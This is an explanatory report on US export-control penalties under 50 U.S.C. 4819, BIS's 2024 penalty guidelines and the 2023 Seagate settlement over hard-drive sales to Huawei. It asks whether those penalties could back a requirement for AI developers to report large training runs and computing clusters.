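# BIS export-control penalties and the Seagate settlement as a model for enforcing AI compute reporting

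## What BIS can punish and what an AI compute report is

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal deal and bar it from exporting. Its largest administrative fine outside a wider settlement with prosecutors or other agencies is the $300 million that the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 over sales to the Chinese company Huawei.

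In 2024 BIS proposed a different kind of rule, which would have required AI developers to report their largest training runs and computing clusters to the agency. Any such requirement needs a penalty. The export-control penalties are a natural candidate because BIS already enforces the export rules and the fines can be very large, but Congress wrote those penalties with sales in mind, and a company that doesn't report a training run may not have sold anything.

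### Exports, licences and the Entity List

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), today mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). *Part 730*, BIS's introduction to the EAR, defines a "dual-use" item as one that has civil applications as well as applications in the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The regulations also cover purely civilian items and, in general, anything that warrants control and is not under another agency's exclusive control.

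"Export" also covers more than shipping goods abroad. An engineer who demonstrates controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it. The EAR generally cover "reexports" too, which are shipments of American goods from one foreign country to another. They can also cover a product made abroad if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content or is the direct product of certain American technology or software.

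BIS says that a relatively small share of exports require a licence application. A licence is BIS's authorisation for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid. An export may need one because of the item and its destination, which the exporter checks by looking the product up on the Commerce Control List and then consulting a chart of countries. It may also need one because of the customer or how the customer intends to use the product. Nearly everything exported to embargoed countries such as Cuba needs a licence.

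The Entity List, the best-known control on customers, names foreign parties that the government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Huawei is on it. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, generally decides which parties to add or remove. Each entry lists the items that need a licence and how BIS will treat applications. Under the BIS rule governing the list, almost none of the usual licence exceptions apply. A company may still apply to sell to a listed party, but it breaks the law if it ships a specified item without a licence.

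### The offences in section 4819

The export-control offences and penalties are in 50 U.S.C. 4819. Its first paragraph makes it unlawful to violate ECRA or any regulation, order or licence issued under it, or to attempt, conspire to commit or cause a violation. The section then lists ten specific offences.

| Paragraph of 4819(a)(2) | Unlawful act |
|---|---|
| (A) | Doing what the law, the EAR, an order or a licence forbids, or not doing what they require |
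| (B) | Causing, aiding, ordering or approving a forbidden act or the omission of a required one |
| (C) | Soliciting or attempting a violation |
| (D) | Conspiring or acting in concert to bring one about |
| (E) | Buying, selling, moving, financing or servicing an item while knowing of a past, imminent or intended violation connected with it |
| (F) | Making false or misleading statements to the government, or concealing material facts |
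| (G) | Acting with intent to evade the rules |
| (H) | Failing or refusing to meet a reporting or recordkeeping requirement |
| (I) | Altering a licence, order or export document without permission |
| (J) | Doing what a denial order prohibits |

Several of these offences do not require a sale. The clearest case is paragraph (H), which makes it an offence in itself not to file a report required by the EAR or by an order or licence issued under them. Paragraph (A) is more general but has the same effect, because it covers failing to do what is required as well as doing what is forbidden.

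Paragraph (F) covers false statements made during an investigation, in order to carry out an export, or in connection with an export document or "any report filed or required to be filed" under the EAR. The words "required to be filed" could cover a report that was never filed. Because (F) also forbids concealing a material fact, BIS might argue that a company that deliberately withholds a required report has concealed the facts that belonged in it. The company would answer that Congress wrote (H) specifically for that conduct. Withholding the report is an offence under either reading, but concealment is the more serious accusation.

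A report can also become inaccurate after a company has filed it. Section 4819(a)(3) treats statements to the government as continuing in effect for the purposes of paragraph (F). Anyone who has made a statement to the Commerce Department about a licence, order or other authorisation must give written notice of a material change as soon as a reasonably prudent person would realise that the facts, or the company's intentions, had changed or might change. The matching provision in BIS's *Part 764*, the part of the EAR on violations, covers any representation, not just those about licences and orders, and requires notice to any other relevant agency as well as BIS. Suppose a developer reports plans for a computing cluster and then doubles the cluster's size. If the report fell under the EAR, the regulation would require a correction, but the statute's notice requirement might not apply, because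 such a report need not relate to any licence.

Companies have no general duty to report their own violations. BIS invites people to report violations they learn of, but expressly says that this invitation is not one of the "reporting requirements" that it is an offence to ignore. However, a company that finds a significant violation of its own and deliberately does not disclose it faces a heavier penalty if BIS later learns of it.

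### Criminal and civil penalties

A violation of section 4819 is a crime only if it is wilful. The maximum fine is $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. The Justice Department brings these cases because BIS cannot prosecute. After a conviction, the Commerce Department may bar the offender from exporting for up to ten years.

The civil clause says nothing of wilfulness. For each violation the Commerce Department may impose three sanctions:

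- a fine of up to $300,000 or "twice the value of the transaction that is the basis of the violation", whichever is greater;
- revocation of a licence that the violator holds under ECRA;
- a prohibition on exporting, reexporting or transferring controlled items.

BIS gives effect to the third through a denial order, which can also cut a company off from American suppliers.

The $300,000 cap has risen with inflation to $374,474. A 2015 law makes agencies raise fixed penalties every year in line with consumer prices, and eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, part of the government's continuously updated text of its regulations, records the latest rise for section 4819, from $364,992. According to BIS's *Penalties*, a summary on its website, the new cap took effect on 15 January 2025. The law ties each adjustment to the price index for the preceding October, but a government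 shutdown stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 index. So in April 2026 the White House budget director, Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep their 2025 levels. The regulations still listed $374,474 in August 2026.

"Whichever is greater" means that BIS may impose a penalty up to the larger of the two maximums. For an illegal sale worth $50,000, twice the value is $100,000, which is less than the fixed cap, so the maximum penalty is $374,474, or about seven and a half times the price of the goods. For a sale worth $10 million, twice the value exceeds the fixed cap, so the maximum penalty is $20 million. The two maximums are equal at a transaction value of $187,237, and above that the maximum penalty rises by two dollars for every additional dollar of the deal.

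The maximum penalty applies to each violation, so a company's total exposure depends on the number of violations as well as their value. Ten illegal sales of $50,000 each expose a company to a combined maximum of $3,744,740, because each sale carries the full fixed cap. A single sale of $500,000 exposes it to $1 million.

These are maximums, and actual fines are usually lower. Section 4819 lets the Commerce Department set standards for choosing the amount, based on factors such as the seriousness of the violation and the violator's culpability and cooperation. BIS has set these standards in its penalty guidelines, under which it calculates a base penalty and then adjusts it.

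### From investigation to order

One half of BIS administers export controls and the other enforces them. The enforcement half includes the Office of Export Enforcement, which conducts investigations. The office can demand books and records from anyone subject to ECRA and can issue subpoenas. A company that defies a court order to comply with a subpoena risks punishment for contempt.

Many investigations end without a penalty. BIS's *Part 766*, which contains the procedure for civil cases and the penalty guidelines, allows BIS to take no action or send a warning letter. For violations that deserve more than a warning but did no serious harm to national security, BIS can ask for remedies such as staff training instead of a fine, backed by a suspended denial order that it can activate if the company breaks its promises. BIS can also refer a case to the Justice Department.

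If the office wants a fine, it can begin by sending the company a proposed charging letter, in effect a draft accusation, and giving it a chance to respond. The two sides may then settle. They submit their agreement and a proposed order to the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, whom an internal review board advises in administrative cases. The case ends when the Assistant Secretary signs the order. No judge takes part, and neither side can reopen or appeal the result. The official record consists of the proposed charging letter, the agreement and the order, so outsiders can read the allegations and the settlement terms but no independent findings of fact.

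If the two sides do not settle, the office issues a formal charging letter and files it with an administrative law judge, an executive-branch official who hears disputes. The company has 30 days to answer. Any allegation it does not deny counts as admitted, and it normally loses the right to a hearing unless it demands one in writing with its answer. If the company does not answer, the judge treats the facts BIS alleges as true. At a hearing, witnesses testify under oath, but the rules of evidence used in ordinary courts do not apply.

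The judge in an export case only recommends a decision to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to affirm, modify or vacate it. So the head of the agency that brought the charges also makes the final decision on them, subject to challenge in federal district court. The regulations set a target of finishing the whole proceeding within one year of the company's answer, but the judge can extend it.

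Companies have good reasons to settle before a case goes to a judge. In an early settlement, the office generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction. Once litigation starts, BIS reserves the right to bring every charge the facts support, and each added charge raises the maximum total penalty because the maximum applies per violation. BIS also warns that settlements reached at that stage will usually cost more than the guidelines indicate.

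### Compute reports

A compute report is a report to government about a large AI training run or a large computing cluster. In a training run, a developer builds a model by running enormous numbers of calculations over data, and a cluster is the set of linked chips that do the calculating. Governments have wanted these reports because such projects can have security consequences without being visible from outside the company. BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed requiring quarterly reports from American developers on training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters above a set speed, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). In announcing the proposal, BIS argued that national defence needs AI systems that can withstand cyberattacks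 and that foreign adversaries or non-state groups have little chance of misusing. Proposals for wider disclosure have continued. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework in October 2026 for telling Washington how companies use AI to develop new models. BIS is a candidate to enforce compute reporting because it drafted the 2024 proposal, has investigators and subpoena powers, and already enforces export controls on the chips. In November 2026 it extended those controls to remote access, so that a Chinese company cannot get around the limits on chip exports by renting the same chips in a third country (BIS, 2026).

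ECRA's penalties would not automatically apply to compute reports. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the 2024 proposal would have amended BIS's regulations on industrial surveys, which are separate from the EAR, and that it rested chiefly on an executive order and the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial capacity for national defence. Paragraph (H) covers only reports required by the EAR or by orders and licences under them. For compute reports to carry penalties like those in section 4819, the government would have to find authority for the reporting duty within the export rules, or Congress would have to write a similar penalty into a new law.

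The November 2026 rule is an example of a reporting duty inside the EAR. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced computing items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts shipments to qualifying users with American headquarters if the exporter reports them. An exporter that ships the chips under this exemption and sends no report has plainly broken a reporting requirement. The shipment also has a price on which BIS could base a penalty, although the company could object that the basis of the violation is the missing report and not the sale.

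A domestic training run may involve no comparable transaction. The developer may have bought its chips lawfully, kept them in the United States and not yet sold access to the model. If no transaction is the basis of the violation, there is no transaction value to double, and the maximum fine for one missing report is $374,474, which is trivial compared with the cost of the largest training runs. Whether BIS can deter a company from withholding a report depends on what it may count as the transaction, how many violations it can find in one failure to report, and whether its other sanctions can deter the company if the fine cannot.

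## How BIS calculates a fine

The Office of Export Enforcement sets fines using the penalty guidelines in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*. The office values the transaction, decides whether the case is egregious and checks whether the company itself disclosed the violation. These three findings determine a base penalty, which the office raises or lowers for aggravating and mitigating factors. Neither the base penalty nor the final fine for a violation may exceed the statutory maximum.

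The guidelines apply to settlements. They do not entitle a company to any particular offer, even if the office accepted less from someone else, and they do not limit what the office may seek before a judge. Cases about cooperation with foreign boycotts have separate guidelines.

The current penalty guidelines took effect on 16 September 2024. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) changed the base penalties for less serious cases, removed the fixed discounts that companies could earn, and made it riskier for companies not to disclose violations they had found.

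### The base penalty matrix

The base penalty depends on two yes-or-no questions, so there are four cases. The table gives the formula for each case before and after the change, and applies it to a $100 million transaction, the figure BIS used to show what was wrong with the old rules.

| Type of case | Old base penalty | New base penalty | Old base for $100 million | New base for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
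| Not egregious, self-disclosed | Half the transaction value, capped at $125,000 | Up to half the transaction value | $125,000 | Up to $50 million |
| Not egregious, not self-disclosed | An amount from a fixed schedule, capped at $250,000 | Up to the transaction value | $250,000 | Up to $100 million |
| Egregious, self-disclosed | Up to half the statutory maximum | Unchanged | Up to $100 million | Up to $100 million |
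| Egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to the statutory maximum | Unchanged | Up to $200 million | Up to $200 million |

Under the old rules, a company that disclosed a non-egregious violation on a $100 million deal faced a base penalty of about $125,000. It can now face up to about $50 million, 400 times as much. The change also made it less important, for large deals, whether BIS deems a violation egregious. If the company had not disclosed the violation, an egregious finding used to raise the maximum base penalty from $250,000 to $200 million. Now it raises the maximum from $100 million to $200 million.

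For transactions below $250,000, the new rules allow a lower base penalty than the old ones, or the same one if the company disclosed the violation. Above $250,000, they allow a higher one. The old schedule, set out in BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* (2016), sorted transactions into seven bands by value and rounded up. A sale worth between $50,000 and $100,000 had a base penalty of $100,000, one worth between $100,000 and $170,000 had a base penalty of $170,000, and anything larger had a base penalty of $250,000. The base penalty for an undisclosed, non-egregious sale of $50,000 was therefore $100,000, and is now at most $50,000.

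Steptoe's *BIS Promulgates Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies of Critical Importance* says that without the bands, BIS can impose a larger penalty for a significant violation even when the transaction value is lower. The matrix alone does not have that effect, because BIS can fine a company more than the value of a small sale only if it finds the case egregious or raises the base penalty for aggravating factors.

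This matters for missing reports because the fixed cap of $374,474 affects the base penalty only in egregious cases. In a non-egregious case, the base penalty is only a share of the transaction value, so it is zero when the transaction value is zero. Under the old schedule, it would have been $1,000, the amount set for any transaction worth less than $1,000.

In 2024 BIS also added the words "up to" to the base penalties for non-egregious cases. Each of these violations used to have a single base penalty, which a company could work out from its invoice, but now has a range. BIS instructs the head of the Office of Export Enforcement to choose a point in the range for egregious cases by analysing the aggravating and other factors, but gives no equivalent instruction for non-egregious ones.

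### What counts as the transaction value

BIS defines transaction value as "the U.S. dollar value of a subject transaction", which it normally takes from invoices, bills of lading, customs declarations or exporters' electronic filings. For leased goods, the transaction value is generally the value of the lease.

Some transactions have no usable price, such as when a company sends controlled designs to its own foreign subsidiary without charging for them. Where the value is "not otherwise ascertainable", the office may consider the market value of the items, the economic benefit the accused company derived from the transaction, or both.

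BIS explained how it would use these alternatives when it answered public comments on the 2016 guidelines. It said that the "subject transaction" is whichever transaction or transactions the office identifies in its charging letter as where the violation occurred. The office therefore initially chooses which transactions to value. If it believes the price on the documents is inaccurate or the wrong measure, it can instead use market value and, in limited situations, economic benefit.

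BIS expected to need the economic-benefit test mainly for technology, because some technology is traded too rarely to have a market price, and some goes to a related company or forms part of a larger agreement to make or repair a product. One commenter pointed out that the invoice in such cases may show the price of the disk rather than the data on it. Another called the economic-benefit standard extremely subjective. BIS kept the standard but declined to say how it would calculate the benefit or when it would treat a value as impossible to ascertain. Both would depend on the facts of each case. A company can challenge the office's figure in settlement talks or before an administrative law judge.

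The value can also far exceed what the violator earned. Freight forwarders, which arrange transport for exporters, objected that their fees are a tiny fraction of the value of the goods they handle. BIS refused to write a separate standard for them, but said it could reduce a fine to reflect a company's role.

The definition therefore gives BIS considerable freedom when a transaction has no price, but it is less useful when there is no transaction. The market value must be that of items which "were the subject of the transaction", and the benefit must also come from the transaction. BIS would have to identify some dealing as the subject of the violation before it could use either measure.

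### Who decides that a case is egregious

The Director of the Office of Export Enforcement decides. Until 2024 the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement had to agree, but BIS dropped that step because the Assistant Secretary already signs the final order in a settlement.

BIS describes an egregious case as "a particularly serious violation of the law calling for a strong enforcement response". The Director is supposed to focus on three questions: whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew about the conduct, and how much the violation harmed or could have harmed the aims of export control. A case can be egregious even if the violation caused no actual harm, and several violations arising from one export do not by themselves make a case egregious.

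BIS also gives substantial weight to the company's individual characteristics, such as its size and record. The guidelines refer to these as Factor D, which appears to be a drafting mistake. The label was correct until 2024, when BIS inserted a new Factor D, on failing to disclose a violation, and moved individual characteristics to Factor E without correcting the reference. Readers could therefore argue either way about whether a decision not to disclose now helps make a case egregious. The law firm Covington (2024) advised its clients that it does.

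One commenter in 2016 worried about double counting, since the facts that make a case egregious can raise the fine again at the next stage. BIS replied that whether a case is egregious and how egregious it is are separate questions. That answer is coherent, but acting wilfully still moves a company into a higher range and then towards the top of it.

### The fourteen factors

The guidelines list fourteen factors, lettered A to N. The general factors can count for or against a company, and the last five depend on the case.

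| Factor | Type | What the office considers |
|---|---|---|
| A. Wilful or reckless violation | Aggravating | Knowledge that the conduct was illegal, gross negligence, concealment, a pattern of conduct, earlier warnings, managers' involvement |
| B. Awareness of the conduct | Aggravating | What managers knew, or had reason to know, about the conduct itself |
| C. Harm to the aims of export control | Aggravating | Actual or potential effects on national security and foreign policy, including human rights abuses |
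| D. Failure to disclose | Aggravating | A deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation |
| E. Individual characteristics | General | Size, experience, volume of business, past violations, criminal record |
| F. Compliance programme | General | Whether the company had an adequate programme and whether it caught the problem |
| G. Remedial response | Mitigating | How the company stopped the conduct, investigated it and repaired its controls |
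| H. Exceptional cooperation | Mitigating | Prompt and complete information, help with other investigations, tips about other companies |
| I. Licence likely | Mitigating | Whether BIS would probably have approved the export |
| J. Related violations | Case by case | Whether several violations came from the same error |
| K. Multiple unrelated violations | Case by case | Whether repeated violations call for a larger fine or a denial order |
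| L. Other enforcement action | Case by case | What prosecutors or other agencies have done about the same conduct |
| M. Deterrence | Case by case | The likely effect on the company and others in its industry |
| N. Other relevant factors | Case by case | Whether the response is proportionate |

Factors A and B overlap but are not the same. A manager who knows a shipment is going to a certain customer, but not that it needs a licence, is aware of the conduct without wilfully breaking the law. Recklessness is easier to establish than wilfulness. The office may ask whether a company "should … reasonably have been on notice" that its conduct was illegal. In 2016 a commenter asked BIS to require actual notice, and BIS refused because that would make its cases harder to prove.

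Factor J can make a large difference to the total. In BIS's example, an exporter misclassifies a product, ships it without the necessary licence and makes two false statements on the export filing as a result. BIS generally would not charge all three violations, or would settle them for less than it would three unrelated violations. When a single inadvertent error causes many violations, BIS generally treats them as one in deciding whether the case is egregious, but keeps the right to penalise each of them. A company that misclassified a product once and shipped it forty times might avoid the egregious label and still face forty base penalties.

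Under Factor L, BIS may accept a smaller administrative fine from a company that is also paying a large criminal one. This limits what outsiders can learn from past fines. BIS warns that such combined settlements may be of little use as precedents for cases it settles alone.

### The end of fixed discounts

The 2016 guidelines attached percentages to some of the mitigating factors. Exceptional cooperation generally reduced the base penalty by 25 to 40 percent if the company had not disclosed the violation itself. The reduction was up to 25 percent for a first violation and up to 25 percent for an export that BIS would probably have licensed. The combined reduction generally could not exceed 75 percent, although BIS could suspend the whole fine in some non-egregious cases that companies had disclosed.

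A company could use these numbers to estimate its fine. For the $100 million deal, in a non-egregious case that the company did not disclose, the base penalty was $250,000. If the company qualified for the maximum reduction under all three headings, the reductions added up to 90 percent, but the limit was 75 percent, so the fine came to $62,500. Aggravating factors could raise that figure, but the company knew where the negotiation would start.

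BIS removed all of the percentages in 2024. It argued that the percentages had misled companies into thinking they were entitled to the discounts. A first offence might be wilful, for instance, and the guidelines had no percentages for aggravating factors to offset the 25 percent discount. BIS said it could not write a range for every combination of facts. The office now weighs the factors together and moves the fine up or down as it sees fit, within the statutory maximum.

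At the same time, BIS stopped letting companies put part of a suspended fine towards improving their compliance programmes, because it believes they should be paying for those programmes anyway. It can still suspend or defer a fine, for example when a company has limited ability to pay.

### Disclosing a violation, or deciding not to

Voluntary self-disclosure halves the maximum base penalty. Except for small transactions, a company that discloses an egregious violation faces the same maximum as one that does not disclose an ordinary violation of the same value, as in the $100 million example.

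Disclosure usually brings a larger benefit than that, because most companies that disclose are not fined. In 2016 BIS said that about 3 percent of disclosures over the previous several years had led to a fine. It sent warning letters in nearly all of the rest, including some with aggravating factors. That figure predates the current guidelines.

Since 2024 BIS has handled disclosures on two tracks. For minor or technical violations, a company can send a short account and expect a warning letter or no action, generally within 60 days. BIS's examples include immaterial errors in export filings and records lost in a flood. For significant violations, the company notifies BIS and then has 180 days to submit a full account. A violation is significant if it involves any element of Factor A, such as recklessness, concealment or a pattern of conduct. A company that is unsure whether a violation is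 significant is supposed to use the second track.

The definition of "significant" matters because of the new Factor D. Before the change, a company that found a violation and said nothing lost its discount but faced no further penalty for its silence. Now BIS may also increase the fine, or bring charges where it would otherwise have sent a warning letter. The factor applies only if the company found the violation and chose not to disclose it. That could discourage companies from looking hard for violations, although BIS can count a poor compliance programme against them under Factor F.

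It is less clear whether silence also counts as concealment under Factor A, which would weigh more heavily towards an egregious finding. Steptoe told clients that BIS had made clear it does not. But in the 2024 rule, BIS deleted a note saying that failing to file a disclosure is not concealment, which suggests that it can be. A company could still reasonably argue that silence is not concealment, because the current definition requires a deliberate effort to hide or obscure conduct in order to mislead someone.

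BIS announced the policy on non-disclosure in April 2023, well before writing it into the regulations. Officials credited their new policies with changing what companies reported. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Final Rule on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) cites a speech by Matthew Axelrod, then the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, who said that BIS received nearly 80 percent more disclosures of potentially serious violations in the 2023 fiscal year than in the year before, while the total number of disclosures hardly changed. According to Covington, he gave a lower figure in September 2024, a rise of nearly 30 percent in significant disclosures since the policy changes. Both figures suggest that companies became more willing to report serious problems, but it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the threat of a higher fine rather than to other changes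 in those years, including the strict new controls on Russia.

### Resolutions without a fine

BIS can settle a case with a suspended denial order instead of a fine only if the case is not egregious. It introduced the practice in a 2022 memorandum and added it to the guidelines in 2024.

BIS said that it prefers this approach for lower-value violations with few aggravating factors, partly because a fine in such cases can be too small to deter anyone. BIS therefore still has leverage when the transaction value is low. A suspended denial order threatens the company's ability to export, and the size of that threat depends on how much the company exports, not on the value of the violation.

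### Deterrence and predictability

BIS said it raised the base penalties because the old ones were too low, relative to the value of large transactions, to deter violations or persuade companies to spend enough on compliance. In the $100 million example, the exporter could treat a $125,000 base penalty as a minor cost. But that example is hypothetical, and BIS did not name an actual case in which the caps had forced it to accept too small a fine.

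Lawyers for exporters focused on the discretion that BIS had gained. Thompson Hine's *BIS Enhances Its Enforcement Discretion* described the changes as a sign of a renewed aggressive posture, and Alston & Bird's *BIS Powers Up Its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) expected the added flexibility to allow larger penalties. Gibson Dunn advised that whether to disclose a violation still depended on the facts. None of these client notes argues that BIS acted improperly, but the changes do make penalties harder to predict. A company deciding whether to disclose an ordinary violation on a $100 million deal once knew that the base penalty would be $125,000, but now knows only that it will be between zero and $50 million, before adjustments of unknown size.

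BIS wrote the 2016 guidelines to make fines "more predictable and transparent to the public", and several commenters praised it for doing so. The original proposal would have fixed the base penalty in egregious cases at the statutory maximum, or at half of it after a disclosure. Commenters objected that this would make base penalties in multimillion-dollar cases too high for anyone to settle, so BIS changed them to "up to" those amounts. Exporters had no comparable opportunity in 2024, because ECRA exempts such rules from the usual requirement to invite public comment.

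The case for removing the caps is stronger than the case for removing the percentages. A $250,000 cap could not deter violations on very large deals, whereas the percentages still allowed large fines when the base penalty was large. If companies wrongly believed that the discounts were guaranteed, BIS could have kept the percentages as a guide and stated that aggravating factors might cancel the discounts.

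BIS does not appear to have changed the formula since, as the guidelines in force in late August 2026 still listed the September 2024 rule as their latest amendment. Enforcement policy has nonetheless become tougher. In March 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised a "dramatic" increase in enforcement, including higher fines, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Government Signals Intent to Increase Enforcement of U.S. Export Controls* (2025). *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that by September 2026 penalties were rising and that pending legislation could raise them further. BIS can raise fines without a new formula because the guidelines set only upper limits on the base penalty and leave the rest to the office's judgement.

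## Seagate's $300 million settlement over sales to Huawei

In April 2023 two Seagate companies, one in California and one in Singapore, agreed to pay BIS $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei without licences. Seagate had made the drives abroad, and BIS had authority over them only under a rule that extends American export controls to foreign goods made with certain equipment. The main record of the case is BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*, which BIS published with the settlement agreement, the proposed charging letter and a schedule giving the date and value of all 429 sales. Readers can use the schedule to check the fine against the penalty formula almost sale by sale. No judge tested BIS's account, but Seagate admitted the alleged conduct.

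### The foreign direct product rule

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. From then on, anyone sending Huawei an item subject to the EAR needed a licence. But many goods made outside the United States were not subject to the EAR, and Huawei could still buy them. BIS tightened the rules in May 2020 and again on 17 August 2020, after commenters pointed out ways in which Huawei might still be getting foreign goods made with American technology. Under the August version of this "foreign direct product rule", a foreign-made item needed a licence if three things were true:

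1. The seller knew that a listed Huawei company was a party to the transaction, whether as the buyer, the end user or a recipient along the way.
2. A plant outside the United States, or a "major component" of such a plant, produced the item.
3. That plant or component was itself the direct product of American technology or software in certain categories of the Commerce Control List.

The rule therefore depends on the technology used to build the factory's equipment. If a foreign factory makes a product on a machine built with American technology, the product needs an American licence before it can go to Huawei, even if it contains no American parts.

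Seagate equipped its plants in China, Northern Ireland, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United States with machines from two suppliers that BIS did not name. One supplier's laser system inspected disk surfaces for tiny pits, bumps and particles. The other's machines etched and deposited thin layers of material to make the heads that read and write data. According to BIS, both suppliers' machines were direct products of American technology in one of the listed categories.

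The remaining question was whether an inspection machine is a "major component" of a factory. When BIS issued the August rule, it explained that a major component is equipment essential to production, and that any covered equipment "involved in any of the production stages" counts as essential. *Commerce Imposes Largest-Ever Penalty for Violations Related to the Entity List* (Goren and Koehler, 2023) lists these stages, which run from product engineering through assembly and testing to quality assurance. On this definition, the laser system alone brought Seagate's drives under the rule, even though it adds nothing to a drive and might not be a major component in ordinary English.

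Seagate thought the rule required it to examine only the last stage of its manufacturing process, so machines used in earlier stages, such as those for making the heads, would not have counted. BIS called this interpretation incorrect but did not accuse Seagate of adopting it in bad faith. Because a civil violation does not have to be wilful, the mistake was no defence and could only affect the size of the fine.

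### Huawei's only supplier

Seagate was one of only three companies that could make hard drives, and the other two publicly stopped selling to Huawei. At a conference on 14 September 2020, one of those two said it saw no way to continue without a licence. Seagate's chief financial officer said the company was still finishing its assessment, but added, "I don't see any particular restriction for us". Within days, Seagate was Huawei's only source of hard drives.

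In December 2020 the two companies signed a three-year cooperation agreement in which Seagate promised Huawei its newest technology and a dedicated service team. A Huawei executive wrote that business between the companies was about to pass $600 million for the year, up from less than $400 million in 2019. BIS's schedule lists only about $218 million of sales in 2020, so much of that business was not part of the case. In March 2021 Huawei agreed to buy at least 5.2 million high-end drives that year. That contract made the companies' technical collaboration subject to the American Entity List rules "if applicable", so Seagate at least knew that the rules might apply.

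On 27 January 2021, the supplier of the etching and deposition machines notified Seagate of the rule. The supplier identified the American technology behind its machines and explained that a product for Huawei would need a licence if the machines had been used in any essential stage of production, including inspection and testing. Seagate continued shipping to Huawei after receiving the notice.

The notice is the strongest evidence against Seagate. Its rivals' withdrawal should have prompted Seagate to look carefully at the rule, but they might have been using different machines or simply being cautious. The supplier was writing about equipment in Seagate's own plants, and its description of the rule contradicted the idea that only the last stage mattered. BIS's schedule lists 126 sales, worth about $256 million, up to and including the day of the notice. It lists another 303, worth about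 $849 million, after that day, so more than three-quarters of the illegal sales by value followed a direct warning.

Seagate also financed the purchases. Between January and September 2021, it approved four temporary credit lines for Huawei, of $280 million, $350 million, $185 million and $230 million. It approved the largest within minutes of the request. The four lines total $1.045 billion, which is the source of BIS's statement that Seagate extended more than $1 billion in credit. Huawei did not necessarily owe that much at any one time, because the September line replaced the July one.

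BIS wanted to cut off Huawei's supply, but Seagate's sales largely defeated that aim for hard drives. In January 2021 Seagate's staff warned colleagues that Huawei was close to halting a production line because it could not get enough drives. Seagate had already reduced deliveries to an American customer and, as one of its leaders put it, "moved supply to support China". The sales ended on 29 September 2021. BIS counted 429 violations between August 2020 and that date, covering 7,420,496 drives worth $1,104,732,205.

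### The terms

Seagate must pay the $300 million in 20 quarterly instalments of $15 million, from October 2023 to July 2028. If it misses one, BIS may demand the rest immediately.

Seagate must also complete three audits of its compliance with the foreign direct product rules. An outside consultant had to complete the first by May 2024, covering 2021 to 2023 but excluding the 429 sales to Huawei. Seagate conducts the other two itself. The second, covering 2024 and 2025, was due in May 2026, and the third, covering 2026, is due in July 2027. Seagate must send BIS the results and the documents behind any possible violations, but it does not have to publish them.

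The admission requirement was fairly new. According to Goren and Koehler, in June 2022 BIS stopped letting companies settle without admitting or denying the allegations. Seagate also promised not to contradict the allegations in public. In return, BIS agreed not to bring another administrative case over these sales as long as Seagate keeps to the terms. The agreement does not bind the Justice Department or any other agency.

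Finally, BIS imposed a five-year denial order and suspended it. If activated, the order would cut Seagate off from American exports and stop other companies from servicing the American equipment in its foreign plants. That could cost a manufacturer that depends on this equipment far more than $300 million, as BIS's treatment of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE had shown.

The suspension depends only on payment and audits, so a new illegal sale would not be grounds for activating the order, though BIS could bring a new case over it. BIS signed the order on 19 April 2023, so the five-year suspension also ends before the last two instalments are due on 30 April and 31 July 2028.

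It is unclear whether BIS could still activate the denial order if Seagate failed to pay that final $30 million. BIS could point out that it agreed to waive the denial only if Seagate paid in full. Seagate could reply that the settlement agreement allows activation for defaults "during the five-year period". Either way, BIS could still press for the money, because Seagate's export licences also depend on its compliance with the settlement, and that condition has no end date.

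### The fine and the formula

The fine was 27 percent of the sales. It came to about $699,000 per violation, or $40 per drive, and the drives sold for an average of $149.

Doubling the total value of the sales gives a maximum penalty of $2.21 billion, and the fine was about 14 percent of that. However, 119 of the 429 sales were below $176,767, and the smallest was a single drive for $96.50. For these sales, the fixed cap of $353,534 in April 2023 was more than twice the price, and applying it raises the maximum to about $2.24 billion.

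| Benchmark | Amount | Seagate's fine as a percentage of it |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory maximum | $2.24 billion | 13% |
| Total sales | $1.10 billion | 27% |
| 2024 ceiling on the base penalty, if not egregious and not self-disclosed | $1.10 billion | 27% |
| 429 times the fixed cap in April 2023 ($353,534) | $151.7 million | 198% |
| 429 times the fixed cap in the statute ($300,000) | $128.7 million | 233% |
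| 429 times the old cap on the base penalty in non-egregious cases ($250,000) | $107.3 million | 280% |

Almost all of Seagate's maximum penalty came from the value of the sales. If BIS had treated the sales as one $1.1 billion transaction, the maximum would have been $2.21 billion. Splitting them into 429 violations added only about $28 million, because some of the sales were small. If the maximum had not depended on the value of the sales, it would have been $151.7 million for all 429 violations, about half of what Seagate agreed to pay.

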